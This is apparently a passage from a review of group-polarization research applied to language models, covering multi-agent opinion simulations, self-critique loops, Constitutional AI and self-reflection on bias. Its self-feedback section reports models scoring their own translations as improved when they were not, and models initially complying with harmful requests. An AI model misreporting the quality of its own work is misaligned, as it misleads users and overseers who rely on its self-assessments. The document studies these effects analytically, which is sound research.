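In a 1977 critique, Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron pointed out that only 14% of the participants in the first of these experiments had no idea which positions the others were arguing for, and that 23% had correctly guessed that everyone was sincere. When they repeated the experiment, they found polarization on only one of five dilemmas. They also noted that the shift in the mirror-image experiment was significant only when the cautious dilemmas were added together, and suggested that arguing against their own views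 could itself have changed participants' minds. Hale finds this last point unconvincing, since people who talk themselves into a new view have still been persuaded by arguments.

In another experiment, by Burnstein, Vinokur and Yaacov Trope (1973), participants saw either 5 or 25 arguments and the positions of either one or five other people. More arguments produced larger shifts, while the number of positions had no significant overall effect. However, participants who saw few arguments but five positions still shifted by significantly more than zero.

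Burnstein and Vinokur could accept that seeing others' positions sometimes moves people. They argued that it makes people wonder why the others answered as they did and come up with reasons. In 1975 they showed people others' choices, then asked some to write arguments about the same dilemma and some to work on an unrelated one. Only those who wrote about the original dilemma shifted. But the unrelated task might also have distracted people from comparing themselves with the others, so both theories can explain the result.

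By 1977 the two sides disagreed mainly about what role arguments played. Sanders and Baron held that both processes were at work, "with persuasive arguments facilitating the shifts motivated by social comparison". On this view, people shift because they want to compare well with others in the group, and arguments give them a respectable reason to shift. Burnstein and Vinokur replied in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that persuasive arguments alone could adequately explain the shifts.

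The two theories make different predictions about a group split evenly between two opposing views. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments on such groups, with 455 undergraduates. According to the paper, social comparison should drive the two halves further apart, since each half values a different direction, while persuasive arguments should bring them closer together, since each half hears arguments it hadn't considered. In the experiments, the halves moved much closer together. The usual polarization of the group as a whole also appeared, but it was small by comparison. Both can happen at once. For example, if one half moves from +3 to +2 and the other from −3 to 0, the gap shrinks from 6 to 2 while the average rises from 0 to +1.

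This is strong evidence that arguments matter, but weaker evidence against social comparison. The prediction that the halves will move apart assumes that people compare themselves only with those on their own side. If they compare themselves with everyone in the room, the theory could also predict that the halves will move closer together.

### How much each process contributes

Daniel Isenberg's *Group Polarization: A Critical Review and Meta-Analysis* (1986) combined 33 independent results from 21 published articles. The average effect, measured as a correlation, was about 0.75 in tests of persuasive arguments and about 0.44 in tests of social comparison. Squaring these correlations shows that arguments account for about 56% of the variation and comparison for about 19%. Isenberg concluded that both processes produce polarization and that arguments tend to have the larger effect. The two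 often occur together, but each can operate without the other.

These averages don't measure how much each process contributes to an ordinary conversation. They also depend on how strong the researchers made each treatment. Reading 25 arguments is a stronger treatment than glancing at five numbers, and nobody knows how many positions a person would have to glimpse for a fair comparison with one good argument.

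The relative influence of arguments and comparison also depends on the question. Kaplan (1989) found that arguments matter most when a question has a factual element, such as whether a defendant is guilty, while comparison matters most for value judgments, such as how long the sentence should be. Arguments also matter more when the group wants to be correct and members answer privately, while comparison matters more when the group wants harmony and members answer in public.

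Hale proposed that ambiguity is the decisive factor, because people look to others more when a question is less clear. In an experiment without discussion, seeing others' responses did have a larger effect on more ambiguous dilemmas. In a second experiment, with discussion, participants facing ambiguous dilemmas reported that others' responses influenced them more, but the groups' decisions shifted only on the less ambiguous dilemmas. If ambiguity strengthens comparison, and comparison causes polarization, the ambiguous dilemmas should have produced a shift as well.

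The response scale itself can be ambiguous. Reingen (1976) showed people two respondents' answers to a choice dilemma and asked which respondent took the greater risk. One would accept a 1 in 10 chance of success, and the other required 7 in 10. Three in ten people chose the wrong one. Discussion may therefore have produced some of the early risky shifts by clearing up how to fill in the form. This can't explain polarization on simpler scales, such as the students' ratings of de Gaulle.

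*Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020) objects instead that both theories predict polarization in every like-minded group, however its members' opinions are distributed. Gabbay and colleagues add that neither theory explains how its mechanism combines with stronger forces, such as pressure to reach a consensus or to join the majority. The first objection is only partly fair to persuasive arguments theory. The third group in the table of arguments is like-minded and moves the other way, as the theory predicts. But we can forecast that only if we know which arguments each member has in mind. Researchers rarely know this in advance, so they usually fall back on the cruder rule that like-minded groups polarize.

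The debate continued after Isenberg's review. *Meta-analysis*, a 2024 paper on using such reviews to test theories, gives the causes of group polarization as an example of an unanswered theoretical question.

### Differing from another group

Self-categorization theory explains polarization as conformity. People who think of themselves as members of a group adopt the position they consider typical of it. Their view of what is typical depends on which other groups they have in mind, because a typical member should both resemble the other members and differ from outsiders. If the most typical position is more extreme than the group's average, conforming to it makes the group more extreme.

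John Turner and colleagues measured how typical each member is of a group by dividing the member's average distance from the outsiders' positions by the member's average distance from the other members' positions. The member with the highest ratio is the most typical.

Suppose five people answer 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 in 10 for Mr. A, an average of 5. The table shows each person's ratio when the rival group is at 2 (riskier), when it is at 8 (more cautious), and when there are two rival groups of equal size, one at 2 and one at 8.

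| Member's answer | Rivals at 2 | Rivals at 8 | Rivals at 2 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.1 | **2.3** | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | **2.0** |
| 6 | **2.3** | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

With riskier rivals, the most typical answer is 6, so the group should become more cautious. With more cautious rivals, it is 4, and the group should become riskier. With rivals on both sides, it is 5, and the group should converge on its own average. These predictions match what Hogg, Turner and Davidson found. Neither of the older theories predicts that the same five people, with the same opinions and arguments, should move in different directions depending on which rivals they have in mind.

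But most polarization experiments don't mention a rival group. Supporters of self-categorization theory reply that people think of one anyway. *Group polarization and choice-dilemmas* (2007) tested this by telling some groups, but not others, an outgroup's positions before they discussed choice dilemmas. Knowing these positions made no difference to how much the groups polarized, and participants showed little sign of thinking about outgroups on their own. So self-categorization is unlikely to explain the ordinary laboratory effect. It may still matter where rivalry is central, as in party politics, but this result counts against it there too.

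### Agreement and confidence

People may also become more extreme because others agree with them, an explanation called social corroboration. A person who is unsure of an opinion may express it cautiously at first, then more strongly after learning that others share it. This can happen without new arguments or a wish to outdo anyone.

In *Social Corroboration and Opinion Extremity* (1996), Robert Baron, who co-wrote the 1977 critique, and colleagues report four studies testing whether agreement from others makes opinions more extreme. In one, college women rated people's attractiveness. Their ratings became more extreme after others agreed with them and less extreme after others disagreed. In another, dental patients rated the comfort of a dentist's chair, and their opinions were more extreme when fellow patients or the dentist agreed. In a third, people whose views others agreed with gave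 more money to charity and were more confident in their opinions.

Nobody gains much credit for finding a dentist's chair unusually comfortable, so a wish to look better than average is a poor explanation for that result. The charity study is weaker evidence against this explanation because, according to social comparison theory, people compete over qualities like generosity. But it does show that agreement can affect what people do as well as how they rate things on a scale.

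The fourth study repeated the attractiveness ratings and varied how long participants saw what they were judging. Agreement did not have more effect on people who had only a brief look, though it might have if it works by removing uncertainty. *Social Corroboration and Opinion Extremity* reports that a statistical analysis did support the view that agreement made people more confident and that confidence made them more extreme. Such an analysis can show that the data fit this sequence, but it can't rule out that people first took a stronger position and then felt more confident about it.

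### When a more extreme belief is justified

A group can reasonably end up more extreme than any of its members were. Suppose three people are wondering whether the small company that wants to hire Mr. A will survive. Each starts by giving it a 50% chance, then finds one piece of evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if the company will survive as if it will fail. Each should now put the odds of survival at 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

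If they found their evidence independently, the correct way to combine it is to multiply:

2 × 2 × 2 = 8

Odds of 8 to 1 are a probability of 89%, so all three should start the conversation at 67% and finish it at 89%. If they had averaged their opinions, they would have stayed at 67% and ignored most of what they knew together.

Now suppose all three had read the same newspaper article. They have one piece of evidence between them, so the odds are still 2 to 1, and the discussion should leave them at 67%. If two of them had read the article and the third had found separate evidence, the correct odds would be 4 to 1, or 80%. How confident they should be depends on how many separate pieces of evidence the group has, which may be far fewer than the number of people who agree.

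People who overlook this count the same evidence more than once. Three readers of the same article who treat each other's opinions as independent will become 89% sure that the company will survive, when they should have stayed at 67%. If they meet again without new evidence and make the same mistake, they will multiply 8 × 8 × 8 to get odds of 512 to 1, and become 99.8% sure.

*A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) interprets persuasive arguments theory similarly. People who lean one way have more or stronger arguments on that side, so when a group's members pool their arguments, they are likely to add more in the same direction. The paper also describes earlier computer simulations in which every argument counts equally, as +1 or −1. Clusters of like-minded agents become more extreme in these simulations, but that doesn't show whether they have made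 a mistake. Judging that requires a standard for how agents should combine evidence and a fact for them to be right or wrong about, and the paper argues that good models of argument exchange should have both.

By this standard, the group that pools nine different arguments has some justification for becoming more extreme, while the group whose members all know the same three has none. Vinokur and Burnstein found that familiar arguments persuade nobody, which suggests that people at least partly distinguish new arguments from ones they already know. The corroboration studies are harder to judge, because a second patient's opinion of a dentist's chair is some evidence of its quality but little evidence of how it feels to the first patient.

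This account is also limited to questions with a true answer, such as whether a company will survive. It is much less clear what would count as independent evidence that one should like Americans less, so the account doesn't cover many of the classic polarization results. And groups are often like-minded because their members read the same newspapers or grew up with the same assumptions, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

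### What each explanation requires

In the table, "yes" means that the explanation can't work without the condition, and "no" means that it can.

| Explanation | New arguments | Knowledge of others' positions | Wish to be well regarded | Outgroup | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive arguments | Yes | No | No | No | No, the arguments only have to be new to the listener |
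| Social comparison | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Self-categorization | No | Yes, or at least a sense of what is typical | No, but members must identify with the group | Yes, real or imagined | No |
| Social corroboration | No | Yes, and they must agree | No | No | No |
| Rational pooling of evidence | No, if others' positions reveal their evidence | No, if members share the evidence itself | No | No | Yes |

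## Polarization without other people: one person thinking, copies of one model talking

People can become more extreme on their own, although most explanations of group polarization need other people to supply arguments, reveal their positions or agree. Experiments on people thinking alone are a closer match for self-feedback than experiments on discussion, because a model that learns from its own output has no group around it.

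### Thinking without new information

In the 1970s the psychologist Abraham Tesser studied what happens when people think about something without learning anything new about it. In a 1973 experiment with Sadler, people who had time to think about a likeable or dislikeable partner ended up with stronger feelings about them than people who were kept busy with something else. They also listed more thoughts that fitted their feelings, but no fewer that didn't. Tesser and Conlee found in 1975 that the longer people thought, the more likely they were to become more extreme.

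In *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, Tesser and Cowan (1975) had 64 students rate fictitious people, each described by four or eight adjectives, from −7 (dislike strongly) to +7 (like strongly). The researchers selected descriptions that a student had rated 3 or 4 points from zero in either direction. The student reread the description, handed it back, and spent 90 seconds either thinking about the person or filling in an unrelated questionnaire. Ratings became more extreme in 52% of cases after thinking and in 39% after the questionnaire.

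The difference between the conditions came entirely from the four-adjective descriptions. With those, ratings moved outward by an average of 0.53 points after thinking and inward by 0.34 after the questionnaire. With eight adjectives, they moved inward by about 0.13 in both conditions. Regression to the mean could explain the inward movement, since the researchers had chosen ratings well away from zero. Without the questionnaire condition, the researchers would have underestimated the effect of thinking.

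Tesser and Cowan's explanation is that people who know little about someone fill in the rest with details that fit what they already feel. A fuller description leaves less to fill in. Their evidence for this is indirect, because the thoughts students wrote down afterwards did not differ between the conditions.

Shelly Chaiken and Suzanne Yates found in 1985 that thinking polarizes people only if what they already know about an issue is consistent with how they feel about it. People with consistent knowledge recall more reasons for the view they hold, while people with mixed knowledge recall reasons for both sides. In *Message-induced polarization and depolarization*, Min (2005) found that merely thinking about a topic made attitudes slightly more extreme, while analysing the reasons for those attitudes made them slightly less extreme.

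### Repeating an opinion

Stating an opinion several times can have a similar effect. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), in *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, asked 150 students about 15 political issues, such as abortion rights and nuclear power. The students first answered a questionnaire that brought up some of the issues once, some three times, some five times and some not at all. They then rated their support for most of the issues on a 29-point scale.

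For half of the students, the first questionnaire offered only two answers, such as "good" and "bad". The more often these students had answered, the more extreme their final ratings were. The other half used a 9-point scale from the start, and repetition made no difference to their final ratings, perhaps because they roughly remembered their earlier ones. The difference between the two halves fell just short of statistical significance.

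A two-answer questionnaire forces neutral people to pick a side, and they might then stick to it. So in a second study, 61 students said how they felt in their own words, and the researchers told them that having no strong feelings was fine. On issues they had spoken about five times, their final ratings averaged 9.08 points from the middle of the scale, versus 7.98 on issues they hadn't spoken about. Speaking about an issue once had no such effect (7.78). The spoken answers tended to become blunter and less elaborate with repetition, though these trends were only marginally significant.

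The third study tested memory for colours instead of opinions. The researchers showed 55 students Chinese characters in shades between red and blue, and the students named the colour each time. Later they saw the characters in black and tried to recall the colours. They remembered the characters they had seen most often as closer to pure red or pure blue. Nobody gains approval by calling a purple character red, so social motives can't explain this. Downing and colleagues suggest that repetition strengthens the link between a thing and the response to it, and that qualifications drop out as this happens. They also warn against pressing the comparison between colours and attitudes too far.

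Another possibility is that people's ratings change while their attitudes stay the same. Norris (2011), in *Real or Artifact?*, considers whether people misread an ambiguous scale and report their confidence instead of their attitude. Someone who has said five times that they mildly support a policy may be surer of that mild support, and so tick a higher number.

In an ordinary discussion, people both state their own views and hear other people's, so either could make them more extreme. Brauer and colleagues separated the two in an experiment with 35 groups of four students who broadly agreed on five political issues. The students met in pairs, and each had 30 seconds to give their view on an assigned issue. Over 15 meetings, a schedule made how often a student spoke about an issue almost unrelated to how often they heard about it.

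Students became more extreme on the issues they had spoken about more often. The effect was stronger in groups whose members reused one another's arguments. In a second experiment, the researchers told some groups to reuse arguments and others to avoid it, and found the same difference. Part of group polarization therefore comes from people repeating themselves, and it increases when others repeat their arguments too.

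### The argument from groups to models

The argument that self-feedback should polarize a model the way discussion polarizes a group goes like this:

1. Answers sampled from one model resemble the members of a like-minded group.
2. A feedback loop exposes the model to new arguments from those answers, or to a tally of their positions.
3. This exposure moves the model's later behaviour further in the direction that most of the answers already favoured.
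4. Therefore, self-feedback polarizes the model.

A batch of answers from one model looks like a like-minded group. If the model refuses a request 80% of the time, most of the answers will usually be refusals and a few won't, so the batch has a majority and some disagreement.

But people in a group can learn from one another because they know different arguments. A model's answers all come from the same weights, so it isn't obvious that reading one of them can give the model a new argument. Suppose a drawback of a plan appears in one answer out of fifty. The model could always have produced it, but the drawback will influence the model's next answer only if it is in the text the model is reading. A text loop can therefore add new arguments to the conversation until the conversation contains every argument the model is likely to produce.

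The answers can't supply independent evidence, however. If 65 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 95% of the time. But if a model gives the wrong answer to a question 60% of the time, the majority of 65 samples will be wrong about 95% of the time. Taking more samples gives a better estimate of what the model usually answers, but no new information about whether that answer is right. Human groups have a milder version of this problem when their members read the same newspapers.

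In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model never receives the other answers as text, so it isn't exposed to new arguments. Persuasive arguments theory therefore can't explain any shift the vote produces.

The vote looks more like social comparison, since only positions count. But it involves no wish for approval, and it can only reward answers already in the batch, whereas a person who wants to be bolder than average may move to a position nobody held before. The closest human equivalent is dissenters in a group joining the majority, which Lamm and colleagues thought explained much of group polarization.

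In a text loop, a model can read other positions, which can change its answer. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a model acting as moderator had to choose between two plans for fixing a technical fault. Most of the other agents backed one plan, while a minority backed the technically correct one. The moderator was not told to follow the majority, but it sometimes did so even after firmly favoring the minority's plan at the start. It sided with the majority more often when it had favored the majority's plan from the start. The agents also argued for their plans, so the experiment doesn't show how much the size of the majority alone influenced the moderator.

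Even if a model responds to other answers, it won't necessarily become more extreme. It could move toward the strongest answer it reads, toward the average, or back to the answer it would have given anyway. In a text loop, any change ends with the conversation because the weights stay fixed.

The explanations of human polarization that don't require an audience apply best to language models. Mere thought is the closest match for a text loop, since a model that continues its own text also fills in what the text leaves out. If Chaiken and Yates's condition also applies, this should make the model more extreme only on topics where most of what it is likely to write supports the same side. Persuasive arguments theory also applies to text loops, but only while the loop keeps producing new arguments. Social corroboration might apply if agreement among a model's own answers makes it more confident.

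Repeated expression resembles training a model on its own outputs, which strengthens the link between a prompt and a response. But a perfect copy behaves as the original did, so repetition alone doesn't make a model more extreme. Some of the hesitations or exceptions also have to disappear, as they seemed to when the students repeated themselves aloud. A majority vote removes them by design because, like the two-answer questionnaire, it records which side an answer takes but not how strongly.

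Self-categorization explains little here, because neither rereading nor voting involves a rival group. Rational pooling of evidence can't justify a more extreme result either, because all the answers come from one source.

### What happens when copies of a model talk

Researchers have let groups of language-model agents interact to test whether seeing other answers makes models more extreme. The agents are usually copies of the same model, each with its own instructions, opinion or memory, and their weights stay fixed.

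An early example is *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (Ohagi, 2024), which uses "polarization" to mean a split into two extreme camps. A hundred agents running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, OpenAI models from 2023, started evenly spread over five stances on whether AI should have human rights. On each of ten turns, every agent read the opinions of five others and restated its own. A rule made agents more likely to meet others who were on their side and more extreme. When the rule was weak, an average of 99 of the 100 GPT-4 agents ended up firmly opposed to human rights for AI. When it was strong, 55 were firmly opposed and 45 firmly in favour.

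The strong rule put like-minded agents together, but it also made an agent that was mildly in favour most likely to meet agents that were strongly in favour. It could therefore have become extreme just by copying them. The agents also started evenly spread, so there was no average leaning to amplify.

Ohagi also estimated how an agent's new stance depended on its old one and on those it had just read. For GPT-4 in English, the result was:

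new stance ≈ 0.724 × old stance + 0.526 × average stance of the others

Stances run from −2 to +2. If an agent and everyone it reads are at +1, the formula gives 1.25, so the agent becomes more extreme without meeting anyone more extreme than itself. A like-minded group becomes more extreme if the two weights add up to more than 1. For GPT-3.5 in Japanese they add up to about 0.98, and all 100 agents ended up at a mild stance, "better not to give" AI rights. But the estimates come from discussions in which agents tended to meet more extreme ones, so they may not hold for a group that starts in mild agreement.

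A more direct test of group polarization found none. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, based a simulation on Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiment with French students. Four agents discussed a question until they agreed, then gave individual ratings on a scale from −3 to +3. In trial runs, the groups did not polarize with any of three spreads of starting opinions. With the widest spread, where the agents started at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the agreed answer moved 0.58 points toward the centre.

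The researchers kept this spread for the main test, which covered 24 combinations of model and wording. The average rating fell by 0.09 points, too little to distinguish from no change. The margin of error is roughly 0.2 points either way, so these groups probably didn't shift outward as much as the French students did on de Gaulle, whose average rose by 0.28 on the same scale. In 21 of the 24 runs, the group's final average was between 1 and 2, close to its starting average of 1.5.

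The researchers also added a sentence to every agent's instructions to bring out a particular behaviour. Agents told to prefer saying what they really thought over settling in the middle spoke 6.2 times per run instead of 2.5, but the groups still didn't clearly polarize. An instruction that made agents more open to unfamiliar arguments raised the average by 0.19 points, but not reliably. The only reliable effect came from telling agents that they would rather not hold the group up, which lowered the average by 0.23 points.

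Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, recreated 771 human groups from a set of foreign-policy experiments, using one GPT-4o agent with a survey-based personality for each participant. In a task about responding to an epidemic, agents kept the attitudes to risk that fitted their personalities and defended them in discussion.

This doesn't show polarization. It comes from a reading of selected transcripts, and the researchers designed the study to measure how groups react to different versions of a scenario. An agent that defends its view throughout a discussion and ends with the same answer has not moved away from the neutral point. In another task, about whether a military incident was deliberate, the agents converged on a cautious request for more information.

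Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how preferences change as agents interact in a game rather than a discussion. Two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. To simulate large groups with less computation, the researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word in each of the 1,365 possible states of this memory, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities.

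They did this for four models and 11 pairs of words, and compared the word a model preferred with an empty memory to the word that groups settled on. Groups sometimes amplified the initial preference, but they could also create a preference or reverse one. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of 3 settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of 10 72%, groups of 100 98%, and groups of 1,000 always. Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but the preference reversed in groups of six or more.

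A standard mathematical model of the game, in which each agent has a fixed bias, predicts only that the group will amplify that bias. Language models can behave differently because their preferences depend on what is in their memory. Suppose a model picks word A 55% of the time with an empty memory, but picks word B 60% of the time after an encounter in which one agent said A and the other said B. Mixed encounters are common early in the game, so the group may drift toward B even though every agent started with a slight preference for A. A small group is more likely than a large one to settle on A by chance before this happens.

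### Why the results differ

The results may conflict partly because agents drift back to what the model would have answered anyway. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), agents started with different evidence and stances, but the majority view after discussion matched the model's direct answer in about 65% to 76% of cases.

Suppose a model would normally answer +1 on a scale from −3 to +3, and discussion moves every group partway toward +1. A group that starts at an average of +2 will become more moderate, while one that starts at +0.5 will become more extreme. A group that starts at −1 will seem to moderate at first, and may then cross zero and change sides. A researcher who tested only one of these starting points could report moderation, amplification or reversal, even though the same drift toward +1 caused all three.

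Agents can also change their minds without any discussion. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* checked for this.

This 2026 study ran groups of ten agents with firmly held opinions, once with discussion and once with each agent alone, seeing only its own earlier answers. With discussion, the typical Claude Opus 5 agent moved 0.53 points on the study's opinion scale, compared with 0.22 alone, and a fifth of the agents crossed the midpoint. GPT-4.1 agents moved less with discussion (0.19) than alone (0.28). Without the solo runs, a researcher might have attributed to discussion some movement that also happens without it. When every agent started out neutral, the groups did not split into camps.

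The goal of the interaction also matters. Liu and colleagues' agents had to reach an agreement, which encourages compromise, whereas the naming game rewards matching, which pushes a group toward a single word. But a requirement to agree can't fully explain the lack of polarization, because the French students also had to agree and still became more extreme. Models may give way more readily than people, which would leave a group near its average. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared people and models on a reasoning task and found that models' revised answers followed their peers' answers more closely than people's did, although both kept some attachment to their first answers.

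*Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) reports that a minority of agents with a fixed bias shifted initially neutral agents toward that bias, and that adding more biased agents increased the shift. With Llama 3.2, the shifts were faster and larger than in a standard mathematical model of social influence. The agents' wording also became more alike while their opinions still differed, so judging the groups by their language would overestimate their agreement.

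In most of these experiments, the researchers also assigned the agents their opinions. An agent told to start at +3 may lack the arguments that a person at +3 would have, and its instructions may conflict with what the model would otherwise answer. Self-feedback starts from the model's own disposition. The naming game is closer to self-feedback because its starting preferences come from the models themselves. Even there, the starting preference was not enough to predict the result. All four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

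## Rereading, criticising and answering one's own text

In a text loop the model's weights stay fixed, so its behaviour can change between rounds only because its input text has changed. These loops need no training, so anyone can set one up by adding "check your answer and improve it" to a prompt.

### What happens in one round

To get a letter of complaint to a landlord, for example, a program sends the model the request, and the model writes a draft. The program then sends the request and the draft with an instruction to list the draft's faults, and the model writes a critique. The program sends all three texts back with an instruction to rewrite, and the model writes a second draft, which starts the next round. In all three steps, the model computes probabilities for the next word given the text so far. The critique affects the second draft only by making some words more probable and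 others less.

Earlier text makes similar text more probable because models learn from documents, and documents tend to stay in character. A letter with an insult in its first paragraph often has another in its second. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, express this as a sum over the kinds of text that the model might be writing:

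P(next text | text so far) = Σ P(next text | kind, text so far) × P(kind | text so far)

They use two kinds, moral and immoral. For the letter, suppose the two kinds are hostile and polite. A sentence is harsh 80% of the time in a hostile letter and 20% of the time in a polite one. Before the first sentence, the model assigns a slightly higher probability to a hostile letter than to a polite one.

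| Text so far | Probability that the letter is hostile | Probability that the next sentence is harsh |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 56% |
| One harsh sentence | 86% | 71% |
| Two harsh sentences | 96% | 78% |
| One polite sentence | 27% | 36% |
| Two polite sentences | 9% | 25% |

A letter that starts harshly will probably stay harsh, while letters that start politely become more reliably polite. These tendencies offset each other, so across many letters the share of harsh sentences is 56% at both the beginning and the end. In this simple case, a model that builds on its own text makes the letters differ more in tone without changing the average.

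Something else has to move the average, and a low sampling temperature can do so. If the software always picks the likelier kind of sentence, every letter starts harshly and stays harsh, so a leaning of 56% becomes 100%. The instruction to criticise and the rule that decides whether to keep a revision can also favour one side.

Repeatedly feeding a model its own text does not necessarily make the output more extreme. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, cite an experiment in which a model kept paraphrasing its own paraphrases until the text alternated between two versions.

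### Grading one's own work

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave an early and much-cited warning about feeding a model's own text back to it in *Pride and Prejudice*, first titled *Perils of Self-Feedback*. They tested six models, including GPT-4, Gemini and LLaMA2-7B. Each model wrote an answer, then criticised and revised it for up to ten rounds, keeping a revision only if the model itself scored the revision higher than the previous version.

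Their subject was self-bias, a model's tendency to overrate its own output. They defined it as the average gap between the score a model gives its texts and the score the texts deserve:

Bias = (1/n) × Σ (model's expected score for text i − true score for text i)

Errors can average zero and still be lopsided, as when there are many small underestimates and a few large overestimates. So they also measured distance skewness, which is 0 when the errors are symmetric around zero and 1 when every error is the same size and in the same direction.

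The tasks were translating into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, writing a text that used about 30 given concepts, and solving mathematics problems. Translations started at 0 and lost 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major error, to a minimum of −25. For most translations, a program estimated the true score by comparing the text with a reference translation. To check the result for GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini, a graduate student scored 100 of each model's translations from Yoruba, 50 produced before the first revision and 50 after the tenth.

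| Model | Bias before | Bias after ten rounds | Skewness before | Skewness after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 | 0.452 | 0.692 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.803 | 0.885 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 | 0.455 | 0.766 |

The models rated their translations higher after revising them, but the translations did not measurably improve. One Yoruba sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic, which GPT-4 mistranslated as four rats that had developed diabetes. Two rounds of revision kept this error and mostly replaced "At this point" with "Presently". The human score was −11 both before and after the revisions, while GPT-4's own score rose from −11 to a perfect 0.

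The rule for keeping revisions would by itself produce some of the growth in the table, even without growing favouritism. Suppose all drafts are equally good, and an unbiased grader scores each one a point too high or a point too low at random. The first draft's average error is zero. If the program keeps the higher-scoring of two drafts, it tends to keep overrated ones, so the average error rises to +0.5. With four drafts, it rises to almost +0.9.

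Another of the paper's experiments fits this explanation. The researchers had LLaMA2-7B write several independent translations and pick the one it rated highest, with no rewriting. The bias rose from 8.75 with one translation to 20.9 with 32. However, the bias was already large before the first revision, and selection can't explain that.

A model that overrates its own drafts is more likely to leave a harmful answer unchanged than to make it worse, because it has no reason to revise a draft it has given full marks. Xu and colleagues' results therefore suggest persistence at least as much as amplification. They measured how a model's grades drift from the truth, which is weak evidence of how often it complies with harmful requests.

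The models' translations improved and their bias was lower when a separate program with access to the reference translation pointed out the errors. Size also helped, since the bias of LLaMA2-70B levelled off after about five rounds while that of the two smaller versions kept growing. Ansari and colleagues' study of medical answers still found self-favouring in newer models. But later work on text loops has mostly given the model a more specific standard than "better", and the results look quite different.

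### Giving the critic a standard

The strongest counterexample to the idea that self-feedback amplifies a model's leanings is *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers started with a model that they had trained only to be helpful, and which therefore tended to go along with harmful requests. After it had given a harmful answer, they showed it a written principle, asked it how the answer violated that principle, and told it to rewrite the answer accordingly. The answers became less harmful with successive revisions, and the first revision made most of the difference. (The researchers then trained a model on the revised answers, which takes the method out of the text loop.)

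A model that leaned toward complying moved toward refusing without an outside judge looking at its answers. This shift is the opposite of amplification by the sign test.

Writing an answer and judging one are different tasks, and a model can have different leanings on each. A model asked for something dangerous will probably help. If it is then asked whether its reply would help someone commit a crime, it will probably answer truthfully that it would, and with that answer in the context, it will probably write a harmless revision. For the larger models in *Constitutional AI*, skipping the critique and revising directly from the principle worked about as well, so the principle seems to have mattered more than the critique.

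Liu, Mao and colleagues studied the effect of more rounds, mainly with Zephyr-7B, a small open model. In one task, the model completed a sentence, and they then prompted it up to ten times to assess how toxic its last completion was and write a less toxic one. Toxicity fell and then levelled off, on average within six rounds. On multiple-choice questions about social bias, and on a test of resistance to harmful requests, the model reached its best result in the first round and stayed there.

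Liu, Mao and colleagues also tested immoral instructions. They trained a simple classifier to tell toxic from non-toxic text, then measured how closely the model's internal activity matched the direction the classifier had learned. Moral instructions moved this measure away from toxicity, and immoral ones moved it toward toxicity, past its level with neither instruction. When they inserted an immoral instruction at rounds 2, 5 and 8 of an otherwise moral sequence, the measure immediately jumped toward toxicity. They call the effect of the instructions "irreversible", but this result suggests that it lasts only until the model gets a different instruction.

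So the same model can move in either direction, depending on the standard in the prompt. This is still self-feedback, because only the model judges its output, but whoever wrote the standard sets the direction. When the prompt is only "improve this", the model has to supply its own standard, and its prior leanings can have much more influence on what it counts as an improvement. Critique without a stated standard is therefore the better test of whether self-feedback amplifies those leanings.

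Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, come close to comparing the two. They gave four open models descriptions of a person made up of 12 attributes, such as young or old, tall or short, and Christian or Muslim. They asked the models whether each description matched common expectations, contradicted them or could not be evaluated, and then asked them to reconsider. The researchers measured how pleasant the word "person" was in each model's internal representation, using a direction that separates words like "sunrise" from words like "poison". If a model has no bias about the attributes, this value should stay the same when they change.

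After reflection, the variance of these values fell by an average of 89% with one instruction to avoid bias and 84% with another. It fell by 69% with a third instruction that didn't include this guidance. So telling the models to avoid bias helped, but they also became more even-handed without being told to, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to amplify prior dispositions. The paper's appendix includes the first two instructions but not the third, so it's unclear how neutral the third was.

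The results for single attributes were less encouraging. The difference between groups such as tall and short people shrank in only 53% of cases for Llama 3.1 and 70% for Qwen2.5, the lowest and highest rates among the four models. The paper concludes that reflection reduces bias overall but amplifies some biases.

Part of this may come from how it measures single attributes. It divides the difference between two groups by the standard deviation of all the values, which reflection shrinks a lot. If the variance falls by 84%, the standard deviation falls to 40% of what it was, so a difference that has halved would appear to have grown by a quarter (0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25).

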